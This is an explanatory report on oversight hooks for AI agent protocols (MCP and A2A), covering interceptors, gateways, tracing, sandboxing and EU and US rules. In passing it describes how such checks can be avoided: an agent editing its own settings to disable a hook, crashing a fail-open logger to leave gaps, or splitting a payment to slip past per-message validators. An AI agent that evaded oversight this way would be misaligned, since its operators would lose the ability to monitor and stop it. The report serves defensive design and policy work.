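# Should AI agent communication protocols be required to include oversight interception hooks?

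## What are agent communication protocols, and what is an oversight hook?

Agent communication protocols are shared rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with other programs and with each other. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents increasingly send these messages through two open standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). An oversight hook is a defined point in a protocol where something other than a message's sender and recipient can copy, check, change or stop the message. The question of whether to require these hooks has come up because agents now book, buy and delete things on their own, and because so many of them use the same message format. In its July release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month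 of its main software kits. Such a common format gives a supervisor a standard place to inspect messages, but it could also give an intruder access at the same place.

### Tool calls and delegation

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program to turn some of that text into a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that another program can execute, such as a database query or a payment. The surrounding program gives the model a list of available tools with descriptions. The model picks one and fills in the details, and the surrounding program sends the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

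An agent can also delegate a task to another agent, which decides how to do it. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a since-expired draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, separated these two kinds of traffic from agents' conversations with people. They also asked whether both ends belong to one organisation or to two, which matters a good deal for oversight. When a bank's service agent passes a customer to the bank's loan agent, the whole exchange stays within the bank, but when a travel site's agent books through an airline's agent, each company sees only part of it.

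MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers tool calls. The agent's program contains a "client", the tool sits behind a "server", and the protocol defines how the server lists its tools, how the client calls one and how the result comes back. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, the model may find and call tools automatically, but there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a call. In standards language, a capitalised "SHOULD" is a recommendation and a requirement would be written "MUST", so MCP does not currently require this human check.

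A2A covers delegation. Google launched it in April 2025, and *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so the client receives a card, a task number and status reports, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

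Agent communication protocols standardise how agents communicate, as IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* explains, and leave coordination and execution to other software.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a hotel chain runs a purchasing agent. The chain is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it (EU law says "deployer"). A manager types in an order for 500 bath towels, to cost no more than €4,000 and arrive by the 14th. This example is invented but uses real message formats.

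The agent's program first fetches the card of a linen supplier's agent from a fixed web address. The card lists what that agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The program then sends an A2A message asking for a quote. The supplier's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its state, first as "submitted" and then as "working". It can pause in the "input required" state to send a question, perhaps about the weight of the towels. Meanwhile it probably calls tools such as a stock database and a price list, quite possibly over MCP. None of that traffic reaches the hotel. The quote, for 500 towels at €7.40 each, €3,700 in all, arrives as an artifact, and the task's state changes to "completed".

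The hotel's model compares the quote with the budget and selects a payment tool. Settlement is outside the A2A protocol, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide, and Google Cloud and PayPal are building a payment layer to run beside it. In this example, the agent pays through an MCP tool. The payment server may first return a request for more input, in which case the hotel's program can show the manager a confirmation prompt and send the call again with the answer attached. If the server doesn't do this and the hotel hasn't set up its own prompt, nobody reviews the payment before it goes through.

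Here is the payment call, somewhat simplified. The body uses JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for asking another program to run a named function. The notes on the right separate metadata (who sent the message, to whom, when and by what route) from content (what the message conveys).

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call                      <- metadata: kind of request
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice                       <- metadata: which tool

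{ "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,                                  <- metadata: request number
  "method": "tools/call",                   <- metadata
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",                  <- metadata
    "arguments": {                          <- content, down to the bracket
      "payee": "Linen supplier",
      "amount_eur": 3700,
      "reference": "Quote 118, 500 bath towels" },
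    "_meta": {
      "clientInfo": {                       <- metadata: sending program
        "name": "hotel-purchasing" } } } }
```

The line between the two is less firm than the arrows suggest. The tool's name counts as metadata because it works like an address, yet "pay_invoice" already reveals most of what the agent is doing. A tool's developer can also mark arguments to be copied into the headers, the lines above the body, so that equipment along the way can read them without opening the body. Model Context Protocol warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way. But each tool's developer decides what to mark, so a law that covered "metadata only" would need its own definition of metadata.

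The sender's name may also be wrong, because the client program can put any name there. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's list of changes, only recommends that clients identify themselves. The access token that normally accompanies a request is better evidence of who is calling. The call also doesn't include the time or the reason for the payment, though a monitoring system can add the time.

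An A2A message has a similar structure. The A2A specification puts the content in a field named "parts", alongside identifiers for the message, the task and the wider conversation. A "role" field shows whether the message went from client to server or back, but not which company sent it. A part may contain only a link to a file, so a monitor that copies the message may not capture the quote. The monitor also can't assume that all content is in "parts", because developers can put anything in the free-form "metadata" field.

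### Where a hook could sit

A hook inside the agent's own program can capture the most. It can record the manager's instruction, any reasoning the model writes out, the request for a quote and the payment call, all before encryption, and it can hold the payment until someone approves it. It can also cover actions that use neither protocol, such as a command the agent runs on its own machine. But whoever controls the program also controls the hook, so an attacker who takes over the program could switch it off, and so could an agent with permission to edit its own settings. The hook also captures only the hotel's side of the deal.

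A gateway is a program through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic to log or filter it. Because it runs outside the agent, a misbehaving agent has a harder time tampering with the log. The latest version of MCP requires requests over the web to carry the method and the tool's name in the headers, so a gateway can sort or refuse them without parsing the body. But web encryption covers headers as well as bodies, and A2A makes encryption mandatory in production, so the hotel has to set up its systems so that the gateway can decrypt the traffic. Otherwise the gateway logs little more than which servers the agents contacted, and when.

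Even a gateway that can decrypt everything doesn't receive the manager's original instruction or the model's reasoning unless the agent sends them. It also doesn't capture calls to tools on the agent's own machine, which an MCP client can reach without using the network, or any traffic that takes another route.

At the tool, the payment server receives the exact amount and payee, and its records show whether the money moved. MCP servers must already validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. But the server lacks context. If the supplier had quoted €370 and the agent paid €3,700, the request would look normal. The same server may, however, handle calls from hundreds of businesses. If fifty purchasing agents all began paying one new account within an hour, the payment company could notice a pattern that no single hotel could see.

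A protocol specification can define an oversight hook, but somebody still has to run it in the agent, at a gateway or at the tool. The specification makes the hook uniform, with the same data and the same way of refusing a message in every product that conforms. The interceptor proposal for MCP works along these lines, with validators that pass or fail a message and mutators that change it. A2A's existing extension mechanism could support something similar, because an agent's card can list an extension and mark it as required, and a client must then comply with it.

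Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension for traceability, a structured log of the calls that an agent makes to tools and to other agents. If the linen supplier's agent used it and shared the log, the hotel would learn about the stock lookup, though only from the supplier's own account. A hook in either protocol catches only what agents send through that protocol. If the purchasing agent ordered through the form on the supplier's ordinary website, there would be no A2A message to catch.

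Joining the pieces is harder than collecting them. A single job can pass over A2A to an agent that then calls MCP servers through a gateway, and Ghumare notes that builders complain about having to instrument each layer separately. In the payment call above, the only link to the quote is a reference that the model happened to write. Without it, an investigator would have to match the payment to the quote by amount and time.

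A complete record also doesn't settle what the two sides meant. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found growing support for delivering messages and defining their format, but little for clarifying a request or verifying that both agents understood it the same way. Their example is an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, which any of these protocols would deliver without checking which Springfield was meant. A hook can easily check that €3,700 is under €4,000, but a person or another model still has to judge whether these were the towels the manager had in mind.

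### Four choices that define a hook

Two hooks in the same place can still be very different things, depending on four choices.

Oversight hooks differ in whether they only copy messages or can also block or change them. If a hook that only copies messages fails, payments between agents can still go through. A blocking hook sits in the message path, so if it fails, payments either stop or go through unchecked, and the operator has to decide in advance which. A hook that can remove a bank account number from a message can also insert one, so the message that arrives no longer proves what the agent sent.

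Hooks also differ in whether they capture content or only metadata. An outsider who saw only the metadata could learn that the hotel's agent contacted three linen suppliers on Tuesday and called a payment tool that afternoon, but would need the content to learn the prices and which supplier won. The content includes much of what a supervisor wants to catch in a payment, such as a wrong amount or payee, but also most of what the hotel would rather keep from its competitors.

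The parties may or may not know about the hook. A required A2A extension appears on the agent's card, where every client can read it. The hotel knows about its own gateway, but the supplier may not know that the gateway stores its quotes. Police wiretaps depend on secrecy, so a hook built for them must be undetectable to both agents, which is an odd property for an open standard.

The last choice is who reads the resulting log. The reader could be the operator, an independent assessor, a regulator or the police, and the log might be identical in each case. The hotel's finance department would read it for bookkeeping, but if an outside authority can read it as the payments happen, the hotel and the supplier will both want to know what legal process governs that access and who secures the connection.

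### Allowing hooks, requiring records, requiring access

People on both sides of this debate tend to run together three things that can exist quite separately.

A standard can allow hooks without requiring them. The protocol's maintainers describe a monitoring point, and anyone who finds it useful can switch it on. Even a requirement marked MUST binds only those who want their product to conform to the standard, and oversight provisions are usually only recommended. A2A, for instance, recommends audit trails for sensitive operations. It also forbids logging credentials or personal data unless this is required and the data is properly protected.

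A law can require the hotel to keep a record of what its agent did and produce it when an authority asks. This needs no hook in any protocol, because the hotel can log its own traffic however it likes. According to older A2A documentation, the protocol runs over HTTP, the web's ordinary transport, and so works with the tracing and logging tools that companies already have. A standard hook might make the records more uniform and easier to compare.

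A law can also require the operator, or the company that supplies its software, to build in access for outsiders. The familiar model is lawful interception, in which an authority acting under legal process accesses communications through equipment that the network operator must provide. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) imposed this kind of duty on telephone carriers.

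"Requiring protocols to include hooks" could mean any of these, or a fourth thing that falls between them, a legal duty about the text of a standard. A document can't be fined, so the duty would have to fall on the operators who use the protocol, the vendors who build it into products or the maintainers who publish it. An operator can start keeping a log right away, but only vendors and maintainers can put the same access point into every agent that uses the protocol. Live access requires that point to exist before anyone knows which agent an investigator will want to watch, so the hotel's system would have it too, even if no investigator ever used it.

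## How do the monitoring points being built for agent protocols work?

MCP may eventually get a standard oversight hook. Sambhav Kothari of Bloomberg proposed one, called an "interceptor", in November 2025 as SEP-1763. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the usual way to suggest a major change to MCP. Companies were already building many gateways and other checking programs, but most of these don't work together, according to Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*. A bank with five agent programs and four checking tools may need twenty custom connections between them. With a common interface, it would need nine adapters, one for each program and tool.

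In April 2026 the MCP project chartered a working group for interceptors, with three leads from Bloomberg and one from Saxo Bank. That month a rewritten proposal (pull request 2624) replaced the original, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note from a team that makes a monitoring proxy for MCP.

### How an interceptor handles a message

An interceptor is a checking program that an MCP server offers to other software, much as it might offer a tool. The model decides when to call a tool, but the software around the model calls an interceptor for every matching message.

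Suppose the hotel from the towel example wants to check its purchasing agent's payments. Its program first sends an `interceptors/list` request to each server that offers interceptors. The entries in the reply follow a format that *Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) laid out for the April rewrite. Each entry specifies which events the interceptor attaches to, such as a tool call, and whether it handles the request, the response or both. An asterisk covers every event. More events can be added, and the working group plans to include calls to the language model itself, which needn't pass over MCP. An interceptor could therefore cover more than the protocol does, if the agent's program sends it the material.

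When the model picks the payment tool, the hotel's program sends the details to each matching interceptor in an `interceptor/invoke` request. A validator answers with a decision. For example, it might refuse any payee who isn't on an approved list. A mutator answers with a new version of the message. *Interceptors for MCP*, a set of conference slides (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026), shows one mutator that blacks out a Social Security number and another that adds the person's home country to a sentence that didn't mention it.

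Outgoing messages pass through the mutators and then the validators, and incoming messages do the opposite. Either way, the validators sit next to the trust boundary, the line between systems that the hotel controls and systems that it doesn't. They therefore check an outgoing payment in its final form and an incoming reply before anything else processes it. The validators all run at once, but the mutators run one by one, in order of a priority number, because each works on the previous one's output.

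Each interceptor has a setting, `failOpen`, that determines what happens if it crashes or takes too long. It is off by default, so the message stops. When it is on, the message goes through unchecked. The rewrite's example of an audit logger has it on, which makes commercial sense, since few hotels would want to stop placing orders because a log server was down. But the log would then have gaps, and an attacker who could crash the logger could create one on purpose.

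Degiorgio's rewrite also replaced the original proposal's third type of interceptor, which only observed, with an audit mode. In this mode, a validator logs what it would have blocked and a mutator works out its change without applying it. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen, the working group's lead from Saxo Bank, wanted to keep the observer. Pedersen argued that a validator or mutator is something "where the result matters", while an observer just receives copies. Degiorgio answered that the industry was already settling on OpenTelemetry, a separate open standard, for observation. A company could also try out a rule in audit mode and then start enforcing it by changing one field.

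That is useful for the hotel, but an outside supervisor might like it less, because the same field can turn a blocking rule back into one that only logs. An audit logger also runs at the same point as the validators, so it records outgoing messages as they left the hotel, after any mutators had changed them, and not as the model first wrote them.

### Does an interceptor bind anyone?

At the end of November 2026, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed no interceptor proposal as accepted or final, and the working group's page on the protocol's site still listed getting a proposal accepted as a goal. Some companies are already building to the draft. MCP Hangar began in spring 2026, noting that it might have to adapt as the text changed.

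Interceptors seem unlikely to make the next release of MCP, due on 30 March 2027. The review window closes two and a half months before the release, according to the roadmap Model Context Protocol updated in November. Interceptors fall outside the roadmap's five priority areas, so proposals for them face a longer queue and "a higher bar for justification". Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* also requires a final proposal to have a complete reference implementation.

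Even if the proposal were accepted, nobody would have to run an interceptor. The original proposal made running the whole chain of interceptors a protocol operation. The rewrite made it a convenience in developers' software kits, and the working group's charter leaves the internal workings of client programs out of scope. pkg.go.dev's *chain* (2026) documents an April version of the Go reference code, in which the program requesting the checks builds the chain, chooses which servers to add and can restrict a run to interceptors it names. The `failOpen` setting covers only interceptors that fail when called, so if the hotel's program never calls the interceptor, the payment goes out.

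The payment company can put a chain into its own server, where every incoming call passes through it. The hotel's agent can't skip that chain except by paying some other way. So how hard an interceptor is to avoid depends mostly on where it sits in the path and who controls that place. The maintainers also haven't settled the general rule for which party an extension binds when a program declares it. Their roadmap lists the choice between the client, the server, the agent and the host program as work still to do.

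The two sides of a payment may not know about each other's interceptors. The hotel can ask a server for its list of interceptors, but after the hotel's own interceptors have run, the payment server receives an ordinary tool call. MCP Hangar runs its product mainly as a transparent sidecar, a program beside the server that handles traffic without either end having to direct it there.

Bloomberg's experience is the main evidence that these monitoring points work in practice. In the abstract for their talk, Degiorgio and Chan cited production use "in a regulated financial environment" and compared the proposal with similar features that Amazon and OpenAI already offer in their own products. The slides describe three interceptors. One checks that the research cited in an answer exists, another checks that a table is correctly formatted, and a third adds earnings dates and recent news to a user's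 question. The slides have no figures on how many errors the checks caught, how often they were wrong or how much delay they added. All three interceptors are meant to improve answers, and none restrains an agent that is doing something it shouldn't, so this is thin evidence that interceptors work for oversight.

### Traces and logs

Companies that want to follow a job through several programs generally use traces. A trace gives the whole job one identifier. Each step also gets its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that triggered it, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence. In the towel purchase, a trace would link the payment to the quote.

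The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 documents where to put these identifiers in a message. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the fields, which follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry. The revision also began to retire MCP's own logging feature, which will stay for at least a year, and developers are supposed to switch to OpenTelemetry or to a program's local error output. In the meantime, a server may send a client log messages only about requests for which the client asked for them. (The server can still keep its own records.)

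The July revision made monitoring a little harder by removing sessions. Previously, an MCP connection could have a session number, which a monitor could use to group an agent's calls. A monitor now depends on clients sending trace identifiers or something similar.

A2A leaves tracing to ordinary web practice. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a guide written shortly before version 1.0, advises both sides to take part in tracing and to pass trace identifiers in HTTP headers. MCP's convention puts them in the message body instead. The linen supplier's agent, which gets a request over A2A and then looks up stock over MCP, would have to copy the identifiers from the headers into the message body, and the supplier decides whether it does. Google's optional traceability extension goes further by letting an agent's log include the logs of the agents it called, provided they also support the extension.

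Duraphe pointed out roughly this gap in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, written in September 2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Duraphe credits the July release with improving access control, because a company's IT department can now decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, through the same identity services it uses for staff. But MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, so after an incident the company may still be unable to find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

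MCP now documents fields for tracing, so "lacks" is a bit strong. But those fields only connect records that somebody has to keep, by choice or because the law requires it, and a trace identifier doesn't identify the person behind a request. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agents for Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines), proposes a partial fix in *0033 Observability*. Each step would carry an identifier for the user who delegated the authority. The calling program would presumably fill that in, so an investigator would also want firmer evidence. MCP's maintainers have made agent identity one of their five priorities, partly because the current login system is designed for a person who is there to consent in a browser.

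OpenTelemetry is also passive. It can record that the agent called the payment tool, how long the call took and whether it succeeded. But Wu et al. (2026) point out in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* that OpenTelemetry isn't built to judge what an agent decides, and that a trace has no way to mark a step as high-risk and on hold for a person's approval.

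### Gateways

A gateway, unlike a trace, can block a call. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) surveyed twelve gateways and similar programs for MCP in early 2026 and found that no two were interchangeable without changing the client's or server's settings. The twelve were a convenience sample, but the result fits the interceptor group's complaint. Gaikwad describes seven ways such a program can work.

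| Mode | What it does | Who installs it | Is the client set up to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Passes messages on unread, for instance between a local and a web connection | Client's operator | Yes |
| Forward | Takes all the client's calls and passes each to the right server | Client's operator | Yes |
| Reverse | Stands in front of servers and looks like one | Server's operator | No |
| Transparent | Catches traffic that the network has redirected | Network's operator | No |
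| Sidecar | Sits beside a single server and applies interceptors | Server's operator | No |
| Federation | Connects other gateways to each other | Anyone | Yes |
| Conversion | Makes an ordinary web service look like an agent tool | Server's operator | No |

The hotel would probably choose a forward gateway for its purchasing agent. The payment company might have a reverse gateway in front of its servers, and the hotel's agent couldn't tell that gateway from the payment server itself. Gaikwad found no finished product that worked as a sidecar, though MCP Hangar describes its own product as a sidecar.

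To read encrypted traffic, a gateway answers the agent's connection in place of the real server, using a certificate in that server's name, and opens a second connection to the server. The agent's machine accepts the certificate only if it trusts the issuer, which on company machines is typically the company. A company can therefore read its own agents' traffic fairly easily, while an outsider would need the company's help or a way to subvert that trust. Gaikwad recommends a transparent gateway for logging all MCP traffic "without touching clients or servers", but this works only where the machines already trust the issuer, and it misses calls to tools on the agent's own machine.

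Under Gaikwad's draft, the other party can sometimes tell that a gateway is present. Each gateway should add its name, mode, version and the time to a list inside the message, so that clients and operators can trace the route. But a transparent gateway that reads only headers isn't allowed to change the message body, so it couldn't add itself to the list and would stay hidden.

Gaikwad also recommends that the gateway hold the keys for the servers behind it and that the agent never have them. An agent that bypassed the gateway would then lack the keys to use those servers. This is a strong control that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it makes the gateway a tempting target for attackers.

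None of this is a standard yet. The documents by Gaikwad and Wu et al. are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. Gaikwad submitted the first as an individual, and its requirements apply only to gateways whose makers claim to follow them. The MCP project, however, has adopted the trace fields and the headers that show a request's method and tool.

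### Stopping an agent from outside

Wu et al. focus mainly on telecoms networks, which agents increasingly help to run, and they cover intervention as well as monitoring. Operators usually stop an agent by killing its process, revoking its keys, suspending its account or blocking its network access. Wu et al. consider these methods primitive. They can be effective, but they don't preserve the agent's progress and can't stop one kind of action while the rest continue. If the hotel killed its purchasing agent halfway through an order, the supplier might ship the towels and never be paid.

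Some developer frameworks can pause an agent and wait for a person's decision, but only through the framework's own code. Wu et al. find no standard interface through which an authorised party outside the agent could order an intervention and get a guaranteed response. They want the interventions to include redirecting the agent, narrowing its task, suspending it and rolling back its actions. Their draft only states the problem and deliberately chooses no protocol. Such an interface would come closer to giving an authority live access than anything in MCP or A2A, although the authorised party Wu et al. have in mind seems to be the network's own operator.

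*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) proposes that each agent carry a signed document listing the tools it may use. An agent that handles invoices, for example, could read them and flag them for review but not approve payments. Software would check every tool call against the list before the call ran, and would log any refusal and report it to whoever supervises the agent. Two or more warning signs within 60 seconds, such as a forbidden tool call and unusually fast spending, would suspend the agent at once. Larsson's reason for immediate suspension is that attackers exploit the delay between an alarm and a person's response.

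Larsson's design could spread without a law requiring it. Agents with a valid signed document would refuse connections from agents without one, unless their own permissions allowed an exception. If enough companies joined, a supplier that stayed out would lose customers. But no IETF working group adopted the draft, and it expired in October 2026.

Checks like these can only evaluate the messages that reach them, and many evaluate one message at a time. Wu et al. note that most current safeguards can't evaluate a series of steps that are each acceptable but unacceptable together. For example, an agent with a limit of €4,000 per payment could split a €12,000 order into three payments, and a validator that kept no running total would approve them all.

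Isolation, or sandboxing, deals with traffic that avoids the checks. The operator runs the agent in a restricted environment, and as long as the sandbox holds, even an agent under an attacker's control can't get out. The hotel's network rules could block every connection except the one to the gateway, so an agent that edited its own settings or tried to order through the supplier's ordinary website still couldn't bypass the gateway. The hotel could also issue keys that expire within the hour and work only for payments. But permissions that suit a routine order may be too narrow for an unusual one, as Wu et al. acknowledge, and companies then feel pressure to grant broader access than they need to.

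A sandbox doesn't check whether €3,700 is going to the right payee, so the hotel would still want a validator or a gateway rule for that. The hotel could set all of this up today without any change to MCP or A2A. It couldn't do the same for the supplier's agent, and would mostly have to trust what the supplier said about that agent's controls.

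## What do existing laws require, and what has been proposed?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main US bill on agents would require MCP or A2A to contain an oversight hook. The EU law requires logs and human oversight for some AI systems, and the US bill would require records from some consumer agents, but both apply to companies, not protocols. Some researchers want more, such as logs that several companies can combine or a legal check before each action an agent takes, but they don't propose a mandatory hook in either protocol.

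### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI inside some regulated products. Some duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the operator.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers of high-risk systems to make them able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support later monitoring by both the provider and the operator. As Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out, the law sets no format and names no fields, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when somebody used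 the system, which database it searched, what produced a match and who verified the result. Other providers could presumably comply with OpenTelemetry traces, a gateway's log or a logging tool they wrote themselves.

Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for operators. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, which limits their reach for agents. If a recruitment agent asks another company's agent to verify a degree, the second company holds part of the record, and neither article entitles the first company to see it. Help Net Security notes that ordinary software logs capture tool calls well enough, but that a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody has altered them.

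The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This is more demanding than killing the process. The operator must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the operator has reason to think that the system presents a risk, the operator must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. None of these rules requires a person to approve each tool call.

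Of the Act's rules, those on monitoring after sale come closest to covering agent traffic. Under *Article 72*, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs, including, "where relevant", how it interacts with other AI systems. According to *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes other devices and software, so it could well cover a tool behind an MCP server. But the provider works from whatever data its operators and other sources supply, and the article doesn't require the company running the other system to share anything.

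The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amendment on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, so providers of stand-alone systems may have only three months to use them.

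### Which agents fall outside the Act's main duties

The Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act's drafters chose to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. An agent's legal position therefore depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also judges whether people are creditworthy. Agents for customer service, coding, marketing and research are mostly subject to a lighter duty to disclose the use of AI, along with other laws such as the EU's data protection rules.

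The hotel's purchasing agent and the linen supplier's agent are therefore almost certainly outside the high-risk rules, so the AI Act would not require either company to log the €3,700 payment.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren worries that many such agents might cause harm together even if each is harmless on its own, and that no provider would have to assess the combination. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would close part of this gap. If several modules together influence a high-risk decision, the Commission would treat them as one system, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into parts that each look harmless. This approach still wouldn't cover agents that belong to different companies and merely deal with each other, unless the whole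 arrangement served a high-risk purpose.

Nugteren suggests that the Commission consider classifying some agents as high-risk whatever their field. The test would consider how independently an agent acts and what its tools can access, since an agent that can only query a search engine is very different from one with access to a bank account. This approach might cover the hotel's agent, but it would also bring many routine business programs under the Act. A hotel chain might reasonably object to doing the same paperwork for buying towels as for screening job applicants.

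The Act could still influence protocols through technical standards. European standards bodies are writing standards that translate the Act's duties into engineering requirements, and a company that follows the approved versions is presumed to comply. According to Nannini and colleagues, one draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another specifically covers logging by AI systems. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, but most drafts were still confidential early that year, so it's hard to tell how fully they will cover messages between agents. The standards are also voluntary, so a company that logged its agents some other way could still try to show that it met the law.

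### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

The main US bill on agents is mostly about competition. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to open their services to agents that their users choose. The companies that offer these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

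In return, each agent would have duties to its user that contracts couldn't waive. One is to "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and provide them when the user asks. The agent would have to record actions as they happen, but this wouldn't give anyone a live feed. The user could tell the agent to delete its records, which would protect privacy but also let someone who used an agent for fraud erase the evidence. The FTC would have its usual powers to investigate, but it could only obtain records that still existed.

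The draft would also bar an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. With permission, the second agent would take on the same duties, including keeping records. Records would therefore follow the task down the chain, so the law would require part of what Google's traceability extension does in software. The records wouldn't cover the seller's side, because the seller's agent acts for the seller. The bill wouldn't cover the hotel's towel purchase at all, because the two agents deal directly and no giant platform is involved.

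The bill deals most directly with protocols in its instructions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Within 180 days, NIST would have to identify suitable open protocols, or publish model standards if none existed. These would cover credentials that a user can limit and revoke, checks on an agent's identity, and "auditable records" of what agents do. NIST could therefore favour a protocol with a good logging feature over one without. But the draft doesn't say that agents must use the protocols NIST identifies, though the FTC, which would write the detailed rules, could perhaps try to require it.

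Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, this version keeps the duty to maintain records and NIST's role, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Warner presented it with the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to test advanced models for security before deployment and would create a voluntary system for reporting incidents. As the firm describes it, the second bill would impose no duty to monitor agents' messages after the agents are deployed.

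Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reads the AI AGENT Act as needing reliable records of what an agent did and why, and doubts that these are technically possible yet, because reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning aren't available (*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026). But the draft's records clause covers only actions, and software can log a payment without recording the reason for it. Goodman's objection matters more for the bill's other duties. For example, an agent must not favour its own provider at the user's expense, and a list of purchases may not show whether it chose a more expensive hotel to benefit its provider or by mistake. Goodman doesn't think this problem is fatal to the bill, because a law can push the technology forward if the institutions behind the law are capable enough.

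Singapore has taken a softer approach, issuing guidance instead of a statute. According to Nugteren, its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI warns that when several agents interact, one agent's mistake can quickly spread to the others. That is a good reason to monitor the traffic between agents, but the framework doesn't legally require anyone to do so.

### Logs that several companies can join

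In 2024, Alan Chan and co-authors examined three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in something, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. Much of the later discussion builds on these. They also considered the effects on privacy and the concentration of power, since whoever collects the logs learns a lot about everyone whose agents appear in them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that an identifier can show that an agent took part without showing which person or company is responsible.

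Nugteren's brief applies similar ideas to the EU, because each company sees only its own part of a shared job. The reporting rules split the information further, since developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. If a model's behavior and a company's setup together caused an accident, each authority might receive only part of the explanation.

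Nugteren therefore wants European standards bodies to support secure, interoperable standards for communication between agents, with verifiable identifiers and "cross-provider logging requirements". This is close to a hook in the protocol, because the logging would be part of the standard agents use to communicate. But Nugteren asks the bodies only to support the standard's development, and recommends practical pilots before requirements are finalized. The proposal also doesn't include live access for an authority. The logs would be used to reconstruct events afterwards, with more detail and longer storage where the risk is greater.

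Some of Nugteren's evidence suggests that logs wouldn't be enough. The brief cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and co-authors, in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. The experiment used full logs, which companies dealing with each other would rarely have. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the AI accuracy figures are probably out of date. But experts who struggle with complete logs would presumably do worse with half of them, and this is the better argument for Nugteren's proposal.

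### A legal check before every action

Blycha and colleagues go further than Nugteren by proposing to check actions before they happen. Their "legal interlock" is a plug-in on the agent's side that compares each proposed action with machine-readable contracts and company policies. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a service that keeps a record of the agent's current legal status, and the agent cannot influence the decision.

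In the towel purchase, the hotel's policy might cap payments at €4,000, and its contract with the supplier might name one bank account. Both companies' interlocks would run the same version of the contract's clauses. Each would then submit a signed statement of its verdict and a digest of the exchange, a short code that changes if anyone alters the exchange. If the two statements didn't match, the system would record the discrepancy against both companies. The hotel would no longer have to take the supplier's word for which rules the supplier's agent had applied, and neither company would have to reveal its prices to an outsider.

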